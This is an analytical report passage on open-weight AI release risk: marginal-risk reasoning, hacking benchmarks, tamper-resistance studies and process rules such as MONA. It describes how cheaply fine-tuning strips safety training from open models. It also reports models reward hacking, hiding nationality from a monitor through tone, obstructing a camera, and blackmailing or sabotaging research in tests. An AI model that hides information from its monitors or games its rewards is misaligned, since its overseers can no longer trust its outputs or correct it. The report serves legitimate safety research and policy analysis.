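Closed developers can meet part of this need by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version of a model. Anthropic did so in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a company has to choose the participants in advance, and a small firm that has just discovered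 a break-in probably isn't one of them. Open weights are available to anyone, including that firm and its attacker.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues developed the framework that supporters most often rely on. It asks how much a release adds to the risk that society already faces, which they call marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The answer depends on what would happen without the release. Suppose that criminals would carry out 10 successful attacks a year with ordinary hacking tools, 12 if they also had a well-guarded closed model, and 20 if they had a new open model. The open release adds 10 attacks compared with having no AI, but 8 compared with offering the same model as a guarded service. If an older open model already made 19 attacks possible, the new one adds only 1. (Many releases that each add little can still add up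 to a lot, which is the ratchet problem.)

The framework has six steps. Kapoor and colleagues worked through them for two kinds of misuse, using the evidence available in early 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws to attack | Making sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, search software for flaws | Individuals and online groups alter pictures without consent |
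| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already have automated search tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools already exist |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, defenders' own searches, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can take down known images |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Several real incidents; non-experts can now depict a specific person |
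| 5. Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, since many image models run on a laptop or phone |
| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and the balance between attack and defence stays stable | Models already released will continue to cause harm |

They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a considerable amount in the second. They also supported cracking down on the distribution of models tailored to make such images, which they thought was feasible and justified. So the framework doesn't support leaving every derivative unrestricted, and it requires a separate argument about each kind of harm.

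### Who has to prove what

Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to seven published studies of misuse, each on a different danger, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They argue that those six studies weren't enough on their own to show that open models made society less safe, though they don't call the studies flawed. In practice, this puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, and developers can keep publishing weights as long as good evidence is missing.

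Özcan and colleagues instead put the burden of proof on the developer. If there is too little evidence to tell how dangerous a model is, their rule forbids the release, while the other rule permits it.

A developer that wrongly holds back a model can publish it later, although users lose the benefits in the meantime. Publishing a model can't be undone, which is a reason to ask for more evidence before releasing the most capable models. But it doesn't justify the same caution for the thousands of small models that add nothing new.

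Kapoor and colleagues don't offer their framework as a complete rule for release decisions. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm a model could cause after further fine-tuning, and recommends deciding in advance what will trigger retesting. It also notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models, which is evidence Kapoor and colleagues asked for more than two years earlier.

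### From watching to promoting

The US government accepted much of this reasoning in 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI had asked the Commerce Department for a report on open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor the risks but not restrict the weights for the time being.

The US government now promotes open models. Hedlin points to the Department of Energy's Genesis Open Models Initiative and wants the government to go much further by promising tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. He opposes a ban because it would leave other countries to rely on Chinese models, some of them more dangerous. But he also favors constraints. He wants the United States to develop open models that lack dangerous capabilities and have guardrails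 that are hard to remove, and to share the methods with China.

US federal testing doesn't prevent a foreign developer from releasing weights. *CAISI's Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is dated 8 July, 22 days after Zhipu (also called Z.ai) published the weights. A test after release can warn defenders, but it can't affect the decision to release. Bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models from being released by developers under American jurisdiction, but none has become law.

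### How far behind the open models are

Supporters often argue that an open model adds little if closed models could already do the same things, so the capability gap between open and closed models matters. AISI measured this gap for hacking by testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and finding which older closed models had performed equally well.

The first part of the test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months before V4 Pro.

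In the second part, the models had to attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even then.

AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap therefore fits the best open model of the time better than V4 Pro. The gap had been six to ten months in AISI's tests of models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, a second government body, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

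The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, and setting off an alarm did not count against a model. A model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

Open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Supporters of open weights cite low prices as one of the main benefits, and those prices help a criminal who wants to attack a thousand companies just as much as a start-up with a small budget.

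The gap changes from one release to the next. The two governments' institutes later tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). By then the closed models had also improved a lot. AISI had warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

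### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

An open model matched part of that jump within about five months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested it and found that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete exploits without human help. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that in one test GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the difference is small enough to be chance.

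Fasano and colleagues also simulated attackers who used simple techniques to bypass safeguards. The techniques worked 64% to 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on the Claude models with safeguards in place. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking abilities available to malicious people, though they accept that defenders can benefit too.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But others have found equally weak safeguards in earlier open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that had both useful and dangerous applications. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The Decoder reports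 that Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without objecting.

These results undermine the argument that an open model adds nothing once a closed model has the same abilities. Attackers care about what they can get a model to do. If Claude refuses to write an exploit and GLM-5.3 writes it, the open release has given the attacker something new, even though Claude had the skill first. Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 against assuming that closed models were safer, because people could get around their safeguards too. That was a fair warning, but the difference between open and closed models in these tests is large.

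The same results support the narrower claim that *modified* open models add little risk. If GLM-5.2 already helps with every hacking task, someone who removes its remaining refusals gets almost no extra help with hacking. Most of the added risk then comes from the original release, and rules aimed at people who modify models would do little to reduce it. Removing refusals matters more when the original developer trained them well, or in subjects where the model still refuses.

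### What criminals do with these models

Evidence about capability is now fairly good, but evidence about harm is much thinner. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues looked for signs of criminal use. They started with a small set of hand-labelled models and datasets, then used the recorded links between models to find others without safeguards. They classed 11,598 of 17,104 language models on Hugging Face as "uncensored". They tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored.

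Lin and colleagues' figure includes any model without proper safeguards, whether someone removed them or the model never had any. The most popular one, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that many people download to build harmless products. A high download count is therefore weak evidence of crime.

Their evidence about use is more informative. They found 52 web applications running on uncensored models, for purposes such as erotic role-play, hacking help and writing malicious code. One role-play service reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. In three underground forums, they found 32 listings related to uncensored models, and experienced users teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots.

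Lin and colleagues' figures show that criminals want these models and that some services make money from them. But a forum listing doesn't show that an attack took place, and an application that offers to write malware may write malware that doesn't work. The figures also don't show how many people these services harmed, how much money victims lost, or how many of the same crimes would have happened with other tools. Nobody can calculate the marginal risk without that last number.

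GLM-5.3 gives supporters their best recent evidence. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Zhipu released the weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. (Interconnects also signed the July open letter.)

How much this tells us depends on how often investigators can identify the model behind an attack. Someone who runs a model on their own machine leaves no record with its developer, and victims usually see only the damage. Suppose investigators publicly identify the model in a share d of attacks, independently each time. The chance that they identify it in none of N attacks is

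(1 − d)ᴺ

If d is 5%, the chance of silence is about 36% after 20 attacks but only 0.6% after 100. A month of silence would then be good evidence against a wave of a hundred serious attacks but weak evidence against twenty. It would not show whether attackers are still preparing.

Controlled experiments could reduce this uncertainty. Researchers could give similar groups the same task in a sealed test network, with one group using ordinary tools, another a guarded closed model and a third an open model, and compare how far each group got. Kapoor and colleagues cite two biology studies of this general kind, which found that language models didn't significantly improve access to the information needed for an attack compared with the internet alone. Both studies date from 2024 or earlier and tested much weaker models than today's, so they can't settle the question.

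### Waiting for demonstrated harm

The signatories of the letter Microsoft published want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Models that make sexual images of real people already cause such harms. Kapoor and colleagues documented real victims in 2024 and concluded that open models had made the abuse easier for people without technical skills. Supporters of openness who apply the letter's test should accept constraints on distributing models made to produce these images.

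The standard works less well for hacking. Image abuse happens in many separate cases, so a government or host can respond to the early ones and still prevent most of the later ones. A single attack on a hospital network or a power company could be the first demonstration of harm from hacking, and the model used in it would still be on thousands of machines. The signatories concede this loss of control.

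Supporters can reply that there are ways to prepare besides restricting weights. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If organisations install those fixes within four to seven months, an open release adds much less risk. But many old systems go unpatched for years, and their owners are often the least able to defend themselves with an advanced model.

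## Do built-in safeguards survive further training?

How much a developer can achieve by building safeguards into the weights depends partly on whether the safeguards still work after someone else trains the model further. Researchers who develop tamper-resistant training hope that safeguards can last long enough to matter. People who want control at the moment of release assume that a determined attacker will remove them. Until recently, most of the evidence came from the inventors of each defence, who chose which attacks to try. In 2026, several teams tested many defences under common conditions.

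### Measuring tamper resistance

Researchers measure tamper resistance by attacking the model themselves. They fine-tune it on harmful examples and, during the training, track how harmful its answers to dangerous requests are and how well it does on general exams. They need both measures because an attacker wants a model that complies with dangerous requests and answers them competently. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to be as harmful as possible, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam, fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may comply with almost any request, but its answers are of little use to an attacker.

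Testing only before and after the attack misses how long a safeguard held. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measure safety S and general ability C every 100 steps, and add up their product over the whole attack:

tamper resistance = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) · C(t) dt

Here t is the training step, T is the total number of steps, and S and C each run from 0 to 1. Dividing the result by T gives the average over the attack. Suppose two models keep an ability of 0.6 throughout a 500-step attack. Safety drops from 0.7 to 0.3 after 400 steps in the first model and after 50 steps in the second. The two models end up equally unsafe, but their averages are very different:

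0.6 × (400 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.3) / 500 ≈ 0.37

0.6 × (50 × 0.7 + 450 × 0.3) / 500 ≈ 0.20

Multiplying the two scores also reveals defences that make a model safe by ruining its ability. Of the eleven models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, the one protected by TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, scored lowest (they report both 0.145 and 0.161). It averaged 0.917 for safety, which they define as the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong, but only 0.144 for ability. Guessing among four options would get 75% wrong, so a model that gets about 92% wrong is probably failing to give usable answers.

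An average can still mislead, because an attacker can save the model at any point and keep the most useful version. A developer also needs to know how harmful an attacker can make the model by trying different settings, which Hossain and colleagues measured.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and RepNoise, a method meant to destroy the internal information that an attacker needs. They repeated the attacks with different random seeds, training software, schedules, prompt formats and data, and these small changes overturned conclusions from the original tests. Tamirisa and colleagues later corrected their software and limited their claim for TAR to hundreds of steps of further training.

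A single run can still give a misleading comparison between defences. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared RepNoise with another defence, BECON. In the first run, the attacked RepNoise model had a harmfulness score of 15.7, against 27.5 for BECON, so RepNoise looked much better. In two more runs with different random seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored just below 25 both times. The paper's main results came from the first run.

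Casper and colleagues describe a wider gap between the results of inventors and outside testers. Inventors often report that a defence withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the most that outsiders had confirmed was several hundred training steps. Some of that gap comes from the different units, since one step usually uses several examples.

### TamperBench

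Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, all with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had already added a defence.

The team tampered with each model in nine ways. Two were harmless kinds of fine-tuning, to represent accidents, and six were malicious kinds. The ninth changed the model's internal signals while it was running, without changing its weights. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 settings and picked the most harmful result among those that kept at least 90% of the model's original MMLU-Pro score. An automatic grader scored the model's answers from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

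Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The six kinds of malicious fine-tuning worked about equally well, averaging from 0.76 to 0.84, so an attacker doesn't have to find a particular weakness. Harmless fine-tuning also made models more harmful, with little loss of ability.

In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families.

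The developer's usual training after pretraining had no consistent effect on how harmful models were after an attack. Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the pretrained-only version. In the Llama 3 family, however, the fully trained versions were usually more harmful. After an attack, they refused about as often as the pretrained versions, but their harmful answers were better. Training a model to follow instructions well can therefore also make it more useful to an attacker once its safeguards are removed.

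Among the five protected models, TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, that model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended one. About eight points of the loss came from not following the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Another defence, CRL, left the MMLU-Pro score unchanged and made harmless fine-tuning less damaging. It did almost nothing against malicious fine-tuning, with a worst score of 0.87 compared with 0.88 for the undefended model.

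The team also built seven defences itself and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

| Defence | Average harmfulness after malicious attacks | Cost to general ability |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two | Large in the version released by its inventors |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Varies |
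| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still at least 0.70 on the Llama models | MMLU-Pro fell from 38–46% to 7–9% on the Llama models |

FAR.AI, a research organisation where several of the team work, gave a more encouraging summary of the benchmark in an earlier entry, dated February 2026, on its page *Saad Hossain*. The entry named a defence called Triplet as the strongest. According to the full version of the paper, for a conference in August, current defences largely fail, and none of those tested resists all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

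TamperBench measures how well refusals survive. It doesn't test models that never learned the dangerous material, so its results say little about data filtering.

### Why the defences wear off

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, May 2026) offered an explanation for these failures. It surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, and sorted them by what they are designed to deny the attacker. Some are designed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while others let it learn but are designed to make its general ability collapse at the same time.

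All fifteen defences rely on limited assumptions about the attacker. Some assume that the attacker will change the weights only up to a certain size. Others rely on the internal representations that the model has at release, a short simulated attack, or a trained link between harmful and ordinary behaviour. A defence that simulates an attack, such as TAR, rewards good behaviour at the released weights and at the weights that the simulated attack reaches, which may be only a few dozen training steps away. It does not train for good behaviour at the weights that a real attacker reaches after 3,000 steps.

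A defence that covers changes up to a certain size has a similar limit. Suppose it protects against any change with a total size of up to 1, and each training step moves the weights by 0.002. An attacker who keeps moving in the same direction reaches the edge after

1 / 0.002 = 500 steps

The developer could make the protected region ten times as wide, moving its edge to 5,000 training steps, but must choose the size before release. The attacker can then train for longer.

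To test this, Zloczower and colleagues kept the attack the same and ran it for 3,375 steps, which took it through 9,000 harmful examples three times. They applied six of the defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and attacked each combination at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each run, and attacked undefended copies in the same way for comparison.

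All 72 defended models were more harmful after further training than at release. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372, though the smallest increase was only 0.022. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the undefended model's 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so the defence hardly delayed the attack.

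General ability didn't always survive, as these four runs at the highest learning rate show.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness after the attack | Ability before | Ability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | 0.241, after a peak of 0.363 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

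The attack on Vaccine made the model more harmful and more capable. VAA on Qwen3 came closer to what a developer would want, because the attacker ended up with a moderately harmful model that had lost nearly half its measured ability. VAA on Zephyr was the one clear success, and it held at all three learning rates. But the defence had already greatly reduced that model's ability score, which was 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr.

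Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single random seed, so VAA's success on Zephyr could be as fragile as RepNoise's first run. They also can't say whether it would hold beyond 3,375 steps. They used one dataset and tested none of the defences that, like RepNoise, try to remove harmful information from a finished model. Even so, their results fit their explanation well and agree with those of TamperBench, which used different attacks.

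### What a delay buys

A defence that wears off may still be worth having if wearing it down is expensive. To see how much a delay adds to the cost, suppose each training step closes a fixed share c of the remaining gap between the protected model and one with no safeguards. After n steps, the share of the safeguard that remains is

(1 − c)ⁿ

An attacker who wants to remove 95% of it needs this to fall to 0.05, which takes

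n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − c) ≈ 3 / c

steps. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. One cent a step is consistent with that.

| Share of the gap closed per step | Steps to remove 95% | Cost at one cent a step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | $3 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | $30 |
| 0.0001% | About 3 million | $30,000 |

A defence that makes the attack ten times slower would be a big improvement by the standards of this research, but it would add only $27 to the attacker's costs. Raising the cost to $30,000 would require making the attack 10,000 times slower than in the first row. Real safeguards don't weaken this steadily, and some hold for a while and then fail suddenly, but that doesn't change the scale of the cost.

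Defenders can reply that even a small obstacle stops some people, because many would-be abusers have never trained a model and a more complicated attack gives them more chances to fail. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Zhipu, divides potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to a developer's. An extra $27 would hardly deter the last three. Ordinary users don't modify weights, but according to the framework, they can download a version from which someone more skilled has already removed the safeguards. Only one person then has to pay for the attack, and if it cost $30 and 10,000 people download the result, that comes to 0.3 cents each.

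Size is a better obstacle. The framework expects the risk from modifying the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because these models need a lot of computing power and expertise to fine-tune and run. The amounts of money are still modest, though. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200 of computing. If the cost grows in proportion to size, a model with a trillion parameters would take

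$200 × 1,000 / 70 ≈ $2,900

That would deter many individuals but not an organised criminal group.

Tamper resistance looks more useful against accidents. Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. This is closer to what might happen if a company fine-tuned a model on documents that contained a few dangerous passages. After the team adjusted Booster's settings for this kind of attack, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The adjusted defences were still largely ineffective against the full-strength attack. A developer could reasonably use one to protect careless users, provided it doesn't damage the model too much and the developer doesn't rely on it to stop deliberate attackers.

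Counting training steps can also overstate the protection, because some attackers don't need to train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simple changes without fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that training-free changes substantially increased harmful answers from three open-weight models, two of which had safeguards meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning.

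### Whether missing knowledge costs more to restore

The evidence is better for data filtering, which forces an attacker to teach the model a subject missing from its training data. Hossain and colleagues needed only 64 examples to make Llama-3-70B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues were a tenth of the size, yet they resisted further training for thousands of steps and hundreds of millions of tokens.

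Fine-tuning also restores knowledge less easily when it was filtered out of the training data than when it was unlearned afterwards. Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning their 1.8-billion-parameter models needed to match an unfiltered model's medical knowledge. Undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, and undoing token filtering took 3 to 13 times as many, depending on how the tokens were filtered. The gap was wider for larger models. The study didn't directly compare the amount of training needed to restore knowledge with the amount needed to remove refusals.

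*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much of this resistance comes from the missing knowledge. Rosati and colleagues attacked O'Brien and colleagues' models and found that preparation that took little compute and left the models' answers unchanged could erase or reverse the filtered model's advantage. After 293 updates, the filtered model answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly with preparation and 58.5% without it, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance of its own.

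That conclusion seems too strong for this evidence. On questions held back from training, which better test what the model has learned, the prepared filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, although both figures varied between runs. The attack was also short, and it used questions and answers on the subject that the filter had removed. Someone without such material would have nothing to train on, however fast the model could learn from it. The paper does give a good reason to stop using the number of training steps to measure how much knowledge is missing.

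Computing is cheap for this kind of attack too, at under $100 by Maiwald and colleagues' estimate, so a filtered model's protection depends mainly on how hard the missing data is to get. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a barrier this is.

### How many developers report these tests

A developer can't tell how long its safeguards will last without attacking them, but few developers have published such tests. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten language models or model families released in 2025, choosing the most downloaded one from each of ten leading organisations. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the model. None of the ten organisations mentioned tamper-resistant training. Six described choosing training data for safety, some in only a few sentences. Casper and colleagues also checked image and video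 models, and found no tampering tests reported for those either.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may run tests without publishing them. But *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also found no indication in public documents that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models after removing the safeguards. Both reviews date from 2025, and the leading open models have changed since then.

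At least one major developer now supports tampering tests in principle. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 was among the nine models with no reported tampering tests. In a November 2026 framework written with Concordia AI, Zhipu called worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight release. The framework also cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models, which makes these tests most important for the largest releases. Before publishing GLM-5.3, Zhipu let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. This is a useful precaution, but it can replace a tampering test only if the partners are allowed to modify the weights.

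Cost is a weak excuse for a large developer not to test its safeguards, because it can run the same cheap attacks itself. TamperBench has nine attacks with 40 settings each, which makes 360 runs. At $30 a run, testing a small model would cost about $11,000. Testing a model that costs 100 times as much to fine-tune would cost about $1.1 million, though a developer could learn a good deal from far fewer runs.

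## Do rules about the training process survive a new objective?

A rule about the training process isn't part of the released weights, so someone who trains the model further with their own reward can ignore it. The model they start from may still have the behaviour that the rule produced, so the rule's lasting effect depends on how much of that behaviour persists under the new reward.

### Approval in place of outcomes

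Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a process rule that a Google DeepMind team worked out in detail to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by doing something its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deals with hacks that take several steps, such as making a test easy early on to pass it later. Developers usually notice a hack and change the reward, but this stops working once models find plans that people can't follow.

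Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a model to choose, in a situation s, the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that comes next, and V is the expected total of all later rewards. V is what makes early sabotage pay. MONA leaves it out and maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is an overseer's approval, a score for how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer gives this score without seeing what actually happens afterwards. The training looks only one step ahead, and any longer view has to come from the overseer.

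Suppose a model writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. The tests score 1 if they are correct, whether they are trivial or thorough. The program is scored by the share of tests it passes, which is 1 for the trivial tests and 0.6 for the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates the test-writing step using the total score, which is 2 with trivial tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA updates that step using only the score for the tests, which is 1 in both cases, so the model gains nothing by writing trivial ones.

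Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. A second model scored the tests that Gemini wrote for correctness but ignored how much they covered. Over ten runs, ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write simple tests, pass them, and do badly on a separate, more thorough set. The MONA model earned less reward in training but wrote better programs. The set-up differs from a normal training run because the team had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement.

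In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and the monitor rarely penalised this. When the team swapped the nationalities, the model's score dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and the swap did not change its score.

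In the last experiment, a simple simulated agent was supposed to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera and score twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

MONA can't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that just prints the expected answers. It also loses good plans that no overseer would have recognised. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. They developed MONA for systems much more capable than today's and don't recommend it for current ones.

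### Why the rule ends with the developer's training

MONA produces ordinary weights, and nothing in them stops a modifier from restoring V. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of methods between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a number M sets how many steps ahead training optimizes. A modifier can set M to the length of the task.

The model may not need to learn much to start hacking, either. In the coding experiment, the MONA models also tried multi-step hacks during training, but those hacks earned no extra reward, so training didn't reinforce them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, they would earn extra reward, and each success would make another attempt more likely. Earlier MONA training might slow this by making attempts rare, but the experiments trained each model with one method throughout, so they didn't measure this effect.

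A modifier could also lose the benefit by accident, by keeping MONA's formula but automating the approval in a way that looks sensible. In a variation on the loan experiment, the team calculated the approval for each rewritten application by letting a fixed model make the decision and checking the result. The hack that MONA is meant to prevent came back, because the model being trained learned to slant its wording to sway the fixed one.

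The rule against rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning is just as easy to drop, since someone modifying the model only has to let their grader score that reasoning.

### How far trained behaviour spreads

Qi, Zeng and colleagues documented in 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can damage a model's refusals. This may be a property of fine-tuning itself. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that weight changes that teach a harmless task can still disturb what the model learned about safety.

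Bad training in one narrow area can also make a model worse in others. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also gave harmful advice in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread as broad but uneven. The model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would lead to bad answers. The developer's training therefore seems to influence where the damage appears, even though the modifier causes it.

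This matters for process rules because a badly designed reward is a common way to train bad behaviour by accident. A modifier whose tests are easy to cheat could end up with a model that cheats on tests and also behaves worse elsewhere, which is called emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examined whether earlier training could prevent this wider damage. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being a well-behaved AI. They then ran reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. The documents did not protect the model from emergent misalignment.

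The effects of good training can spread too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional tests. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the AI's choices, the rate fell to about 3%.

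The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, a situation quite different from the tests. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. In separate experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

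Not all Anthropic researchers sound this hopeful. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that training close to a test improved the test score without improving results on the broader audit. But Lindsey's account is the safer guide to what someone modifying an open model inherits, because most developers have probably put less work into alignment training than Anthropic has.

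Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the test had a different name. Someone who gives an open model a new name and personality might weaken its trained values in the same way, even before retraining it.

### Tests with later reinforcement learning

Very few studies have directly tested whether good behaviour persists through later reinforcement learning, and their results differ.

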